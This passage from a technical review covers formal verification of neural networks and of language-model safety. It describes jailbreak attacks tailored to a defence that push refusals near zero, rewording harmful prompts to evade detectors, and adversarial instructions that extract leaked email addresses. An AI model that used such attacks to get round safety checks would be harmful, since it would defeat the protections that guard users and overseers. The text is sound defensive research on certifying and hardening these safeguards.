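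An alternative is to verify the program itself. The same paper tests eight general-purpose verifiers for C software on 912 tasks with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. Each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time per task. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer on 11% of the tasks, a wrong one on 3%, and no answer on the rest. Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, but one verifier reported ten unsafe examples as safe. On 331 tasks taken from a competition for neural network verifiers, one verifier solved 80 and the other seven solved none, although these networks are small by the standards of that field.

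Those competition tasks also give a rough idea of how often rounding changes the answer for ordinary networks. Of 208 tasks with a known violation in real arithmetic, 206 still had one after translation into C. Proofs may carry over less reliably, because a proof must still hold after rounding at every input, while a counterexample needs to hold at only one.

### Regions in metres

Even a proof about the exact program can cover the wrong set of inputs. Engineers usually state requirements in metres or degrees, but networks train best on inputs scaled to a range such as 0 to 1. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The car must never leave the road, which extends 3 metres either side of its centre line. At each step the wind can change by at most 1, and the position sensor can be wrong by at most 0.25. A network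 receives the current sensor reading $x$ and the previous one $y$, and changes the car's sideways velocity by $f(x,y)$.

A short calculation turns this into a requirement on the network. Let $p$ and $p'$ be the car's previous and current positions. Velocity and wind together moved it by $p'-p$ in the last step, so its next position is

$$p'+(p'-p)+f(x,y)+\text{change in wind}.$$

Replacing the true positions with sensor readings introduces an error of at most $2\times0.25+0.25=0.75$, and the wind adds at most 1. If the network satisfies

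$$|f(x,y)+2x-y|<1.25\quad\text{whenever } |x|\le3.25 \text{ and } |y|\le3.25,$$

the next position is less than $1.25+0.75+1=3$ metres from the centre. The car is then still on the road, its next reading is again within 3.25, and the argument repeats for ever. (The car must also start in a safe state.)

The network, however, receives the scaled inputs $x_0=(x+4)/8$ and $x_1=(y+4)/8$ rather than values in metres. In these units, the region runs from 0.09375 to 0.90625, and the requirement becomes $2.75<f+16x_0-8x_1<5.25$. These numbers are hard to relate to the road, so mistakes are easy to make. Suppose someone retrains the network with inputs scaled from the range −3.5 to 3.5 but keeps the old limits. The proof then covers readings only up to 2.84 metres from the centre, and the car could leave the road from a position nobody checked.

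Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect a proof about the network with a proof about the system around it. In their language, Vehicle, the engineer writes the requirement once, in metres, together with the formula that scales the inputs. The compiler then produces a training loss using a differentiable logic, queries for the verifier Marabou, and a statement for a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle translates it back into metres. Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so retraining the network invalidates the proof.

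The first version of Vehicle worked with one proof assistant. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) connects it to four and proves in each that the car never leaves the road. The paper also proves that a medical device with a neural controller, modelled in continuous time, is safe. Tools that analyse the network and its surroundings together are more automatic, but they usually cover only a limited period.

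Vehicle assumes real-number arithmetic, so its proofs are vulnerable to the rounding problems described above. The proof assistant must also accept the verifier's answer without checking it. The method works only when someone can write the requirement as a formula, which makes it hard to apply to images or language.

### Domains made by a generative model

For images, a box of pixel values contains mostly static, and a confidence threshold meant to exempt the static may exempt every input. Another proposal is to let a second network define the domain. A generative model $G$ turns a few numbers $z$ into a realistic image, and the constraint becomes

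$$\forall z\in[-1,1]^k:\ \varphi\ \text{holds for}\ f\ \text{at}\ G(z).$$

Joining $G$ and $f$ gives a single network with $k$ inputs, and $k$ can be far smaller than the number of pixels. An existing verifier can then check this network over the whole box. In the earlier construction for relational constraints, an engineer wrote the generator as an exact formula, but here the generator is learned from data.

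In 2021, Sydney Katz and colleagues used an image generator to verify a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The generator produces a view of the runway from the aircraft's position and heading, plus a few numbers that vary the picture. Because position and heading are physical quantities, the researchers could prove that, for the views the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre.

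The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Suppose a generator for the spike network learned from the samples 0.5 and 1 and outputs values from 0.4 to 1. The constraint $f\le1$ then holds for everything it generates, but the real input 0.25 still violates it. With images, if $k$ is smaller than the number of pixels, the generated images also form a thin surface inside the cube, and a real photograph will almost never lie exactly on it. Requiring the constraint in a small neighbourhood of every generated image would help, but it would make verification harder. Katz and colleagues instead measured how well the generator's outputs represent real images. They used a finite set of images, so the link between the proof and the real camera again depends on samples.

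## Language models: constraints over every possible prompt

The controllers and classifiers described so far take a fixed number of numerical inputs. A language model takes text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a prompt $x$, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one, adds it to the text and repeats, so every response $y$ has some probability $M(y\mid x)$. A constraint on all inputs then has the form

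$$\text{for every prompt } x:\quad \Pr[\text{the response to } x \text{ is harmful}]\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits a probability. It usually can't be zero, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so any harmful text has some chance of following any prompt. (A program that discards unlikely tokens before drawing can avoid this.)

### What changes when the input is text

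If prompts have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so checking them all is possible in principle. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$ prompts of 100 tokens, or about $10^{470}$, and current models accept far longer prompts.

Distances between texts are also a poor guide to meaning. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, suggests the Levenshtein distance, which counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. By this measure, "safe" is only two edits from "unsafe", while a paraphrase can be very far from the original. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, describe how to define a meaningful and tractable neighbourhood for text as an open problem.

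Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Every evaluation therefore relies on an oracle, a procedure that labels each response as acceptable or not, such as a toxicity classifier or a list of forbidden strings. A proof about the model's harmfulness is then a proof about how the oracle labels its responses.

### Average constraints and constraints at each prompt

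Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and a second network learns to predict their preferences. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses two such networks. One gives a response a reward $R$ for helpfulness and the other a cost $C$ for harmfulness, where a positive cost means harmful. The objective is

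$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le0,$$

with prompts $x$ from a training distribution and responses $y$ from the model. A further term keeps the model close to its starting point.

As with any limit on an average, very safe responses can make up for harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example with two prompts whose responses have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies the constraint, but the second response is harmful. Their method, RePO, instead penalises

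$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\,C(x,y))],$$

which is zero only if practically no response has a positive cost. RePO uses one penalty weight for the whole dataset instead of one for each sample. The weight has an upper limit, so, like the clipped multipliers in *Everywhere Learning*, it may allow violations at some prompts.

| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost network (%) | Safe according to GPT-4 (%) |
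|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99 | 23.74 |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58 | 51.16 |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08 | 72.03 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | before safety training | 7.51 | 41.59 | 21.98 |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74 | 45.91 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46 | 68.60 |

With Safe RLHF, the smaller model easily met the average constraint, yet 23% of its responses had a positive cost. RePO reduced this to 9%. It also lowered the average cost, so some of the improvement may come from stronger pressure overall rather than from the form of the constraint. GPT-4 judged far fewer responses safe than the cost network did, though on a mostly different set of prompts. The cost network's figures are probably too favourable, because training optimised that network's scores.

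In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) keep the average constraint but add a statistical test. They hold back some prompts from training, compute an upper confidence limit on the average cost, and release the model only if that limit is low enough. In 30 runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a permitted failure rate of 10%, no released model violated the constraint. But every candidate passed the test, so the runs provide little evidence that it would reject unsafe models. The guarantee also depends on the distribution of prompts, and Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts may become more common after release, or that users may reword them to avoid detection.

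### Adversarial training on prompts and activations

Adversarial training can search for prompts that lead to harmful responses and train the model to refuse them. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) describes this search as expensive and incomplete. Latent adversarial training avoids it by perturbing the network's internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Let $f$ be the layers before the perturbation and $g$ the layers after it. For a prompt $x$ with a harmless response $y$ and a harmful one $\tilde y$, the objective is

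$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|<6}\ \mathcal{L}(g(f(x)+\delta),y)-\mathcal{L}(g(f(x)+\delta),\tilde y),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the response is probable. The perturbation $\delta$ makes the harmful response more likely, and training changes the weights to counteract it. The limit of 6 comes from *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which finds $\delta$ with 16 PGD steps.

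This is a neighbourhood constraint on activations, and PGD can miss violations of it, as it can with images. Almost none of the points in the neighbourhood correspond to a real prompt, and a reworded harmful request may produce activations outside it. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* reports strong gains in robustness from such methods but criticises the narrow range of harmful behaviour in their training examples.

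*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested PAT, a form of adversarial training that learns a protective piece of text to add to each prompt. With PAT, Llama-3-8B refused at least 96% of harmful requests when the attacks had been prepared against the unprotected model. When the attack search took the defence into account, refusals fell to almost zero for PAT and most of the other non-random defences. Harmful behaviour can persist on inputs that safety training did not sample.

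### Guarantees over edits to a prompt

Chen and colleagues also prove guarantees for models that detect harmful prompts. They make many copies of a prompt, mask each token with probability $\beta$, run the detector on each copy, and average the scores, which range from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The prompt counts as harmful if the average is at least $\tau$.

Suppose an attacker replaces $d$ tokens. With probability $\beta^d$, the masks hide all of them, and the copy is then the same as a masked copy of the original. In the remaining cases, the worst possible detector would give the original a score of 1 and the edited prompt a score of 0. These cases contribute at most $1-\beta^d$ to the original's average $p$, so the edited prompt has an average of at least

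$$p-(1-\beta^d).$$

If this is at least $\tau$, the detector flags the prompt after any replacement of $d$ tokens. With $\beta=0.1$, certifying two replacements requires $p$ to be above 0.99. Five replacements can't be certified at the experiments' threshold of $\tau=0.000046$, because $\beta^5$ is 0.00001.

For 50 harmful requests, the average certified number of replacements was 2.00 with a detector built on GPT-4o and 1.82 with one built on Llama-3-8B. Raising the very low threshold to 0.1 reduced the average to zero in the configurations that Chen and colleagues checked. They chose the threshold using harmless prompts but give no independent estimate of how often the detector would flag harmless prompts in use.

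Certifying many more token replacements would often be wrong. If a request is harmful only because of two tokens, an action and its target, replacing both makes it harmless, and a good detector should stop flagging it. In the researchers' annotations, the average limit for these requests is 2.12 replacements. The certificates are therefore already close to the widest sensible guarantee of this type, but they don't cover a paraphrase that changes five words.

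For small text classifiers, exact guarantees are possible without random copies. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) limited a network's Lipschitz constant with respect to the Levenshtein distance. On news articles, they certified that 38.80% of texts would stay correctly classified after any single-character edit, and 13.93% after any two.

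Other guarantees depend on assumptions about the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes that an attacker's added text rarely works after random changes to at least $k$ of its characters. A new kind of attack might not have this weakness.

Kezins and colleagues avoid measuring distances between texts by checking only the last layer of a classifier that screens prompts. They run 10,000 toxic texts through the network, draw boxes around the resulting activations, and use the exact formula for linear functions to find the lowest score in each box. In all three networks tested, every arrangement of boxes contained points that the classifier would label harmless. These counterexamples are activations that the method can't turn back into prompts, so they may not correspond to any text. The boxes also leave out some harmful texts. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single box contained only 23% of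 the toxic texts held back for testing, so even a successful proof would not have covered most of them.

### Guarantees over a distribution of prompts

A different approach is to specify a distribution of prompts and bound how often the model fails on prompts drawn from it. *Lumos* (2025) gives the example of requiring a safe response with probability at least 0.99 on a distribution of prompts meant to elicit harm. Testers can then sample prompts at random and use statistical bounds like those in the section on theory.

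Wadhwa and colleagues combine this sampling with a search over the possible responses to each prompt. Their program, BEAVER, repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished response and passes finished ones to the oracle. Suppose the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 0.70 and the unacceptable ones 0.12. The other 0.18 is unresolved, so the probability of an acceptable response lies between 0.70 and 0.88. They call a prompt risky if this probability is certain to be below 0.9. In the toxicity test on Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER proved that 279 of 300 prompts were risky, while a method that sampled whole responses proved it for only 34.

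*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) also searches the tree of responses, but it computes only a lower limit on the probability of harm, which can prove that a prompt is dangerous but never that it is safe. BEAVER can prove either, but its standard for safety is lenient because a "safe" prompt may still produce an unacceptable response up to 10% of the time.

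In BEAVER's privacy test, each prompt combines one of 50 requests with one of 100 to 200 adversarial instructions, which gives at most 10,000 prompts. A prompt is risky if the model reveals an email address from a leaked collection more than 10% of the time. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts are risky for each of the five models tested. At the speed reported for the other two tests, BEAVER could check all the prompts in about 14 hours, but this would cover only a tiny part of the $10^{470}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

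A distribution can include attacks. However, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), a paper on models that grade other models' responses, requires a new calculation whenever the distribution, the generating model or its sampling settings change.

### A bound for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, prove a bound that holds for every prompt. Like the correction layers described earlier, their system, VALID, checks the output before releasing it. It aims to keep a model $L$ on one topic, such as medicine. A much smaller guide model $G$ learns only from texts on that topic and never receives the user's prompt. VALID draws a response $y$ of $N$ tokens from $L$ and returns it only if

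$$L(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN}G(y),$$

where $k$ sets how strict the check is. Otherwise it tries again, up to $T$ times in all, and then declines to answer. Each attempt therefore returns $y$ with probability at most $2^{kN}G(y)$, so for the whole system

$$M(y\mid x)\le T\cdot2^{kN}G(y)\quad\text{for every prompt } x.$$

The right-hand side does not contain $x$, so no prompt can raise the limit. For a response of 20 tokens with $k=2$ and $T=1$, the limit is 1 and has no effect if the guide gives each token a probability of 1/4. If the guide gives each token a probability of 1/64, the limit is $2^{-80}$, about $10^{-24}$.

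In the medical experiment, limiting the probability of each off-topic answer on a list to 0.00001 reduced the score on a question-answering test from 73.4% to 66.7%. A limit of $10^{-10}$ reduced it to 47.7%. But the limit applies to each exact wording, so a model could stay within it and still give the same off-topic answer every time, if that answer had 100,000 wordings, each with a probability of 0.00001.

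The guide also can't detect whether a response fits the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when asked how often to shower. They acknowledge that VALID probably can't align a model and can only keep it from generating text about other topics.

| Source | What the guarantee covers | Models (B = billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | every replacement of up to a certified number of tokens in one prompt, with 99% confidence | detectors built on 7B and 8B models and GPT-4o |
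| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | every text within one or two character edits of a test text | small convolutional classifiers |
| Kezins and colleagues | every activation in boxes around those of known toxic texts (no proof succeeded) | BERT, GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | the share of a stated prompt distribution that is risky, for responses of up to 16 or 32 tokens, with 95% confidence | five models, 4B to 70B |
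| Emde and colleagues | every prompt, for each response on a finite list | 2B and 8B, with guides of up to 0.18B |

### The debate over formal guarantees

Supporters of formal guarantees start from the limits of testing. Kezins and colleagues argue that failed attacks show only that those particular attacks don't work. Wadhwa and colleagues add that when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the filters around it, so a guarantee needs to cover the model itself.

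*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, sets out the most ambitious version of this position. It calls for a world model that describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which may prove that the system meets the specification for all inputs, relative to the world model. The specification can refer to harm in the world instead of harmful text, but the world model must then include every future effect relevant to safety.

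Critics doubt that anyone can build such a world model. In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to mathematical models, not to the world itself, and that sufficiently detailed models of the world are not realistic in the near term.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) raises a more theoretical objection. It argues that any sound verifier whose proofs a computer can list will fail to certify some compliant systems, however much computing power it has, because those systems contain more information than the verifier can describe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) also presents an impossibility theorem, about gatekeeping AI agents.

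These theorems rule out a verifier that can certify every safe system, but engineers need a proof for only one system and can design it to be easy to verify. Checking every case would show whether that system is safe, provided that the network is fixed, prompts and responses have a maximum length, and the oracle always gives an answer. In practice, there are too many cases to check.

A harder objection to answer is that a proof may establish the wrong property. The oracle in BEAVER's toxicity test is a classifier of offensive language, so politely worded instructions for a crime could pass. Wadhwa and colleagues reply that benchmarks and human testers use the same oracles and so have the same problem. This is true, but people may trust a proof more than a test score, which makes a poor specification more dangerous.

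*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement by an international group of researchers, concludes that current methods can't give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced systems, but it supports further work. It suggests formally verifying things such as AI-written code and the measures that contain an AI system. Engineers can specify these much more precisely than harmful text, and verified containment measures could limit what a language model can do even if nobody can verify the model itself.
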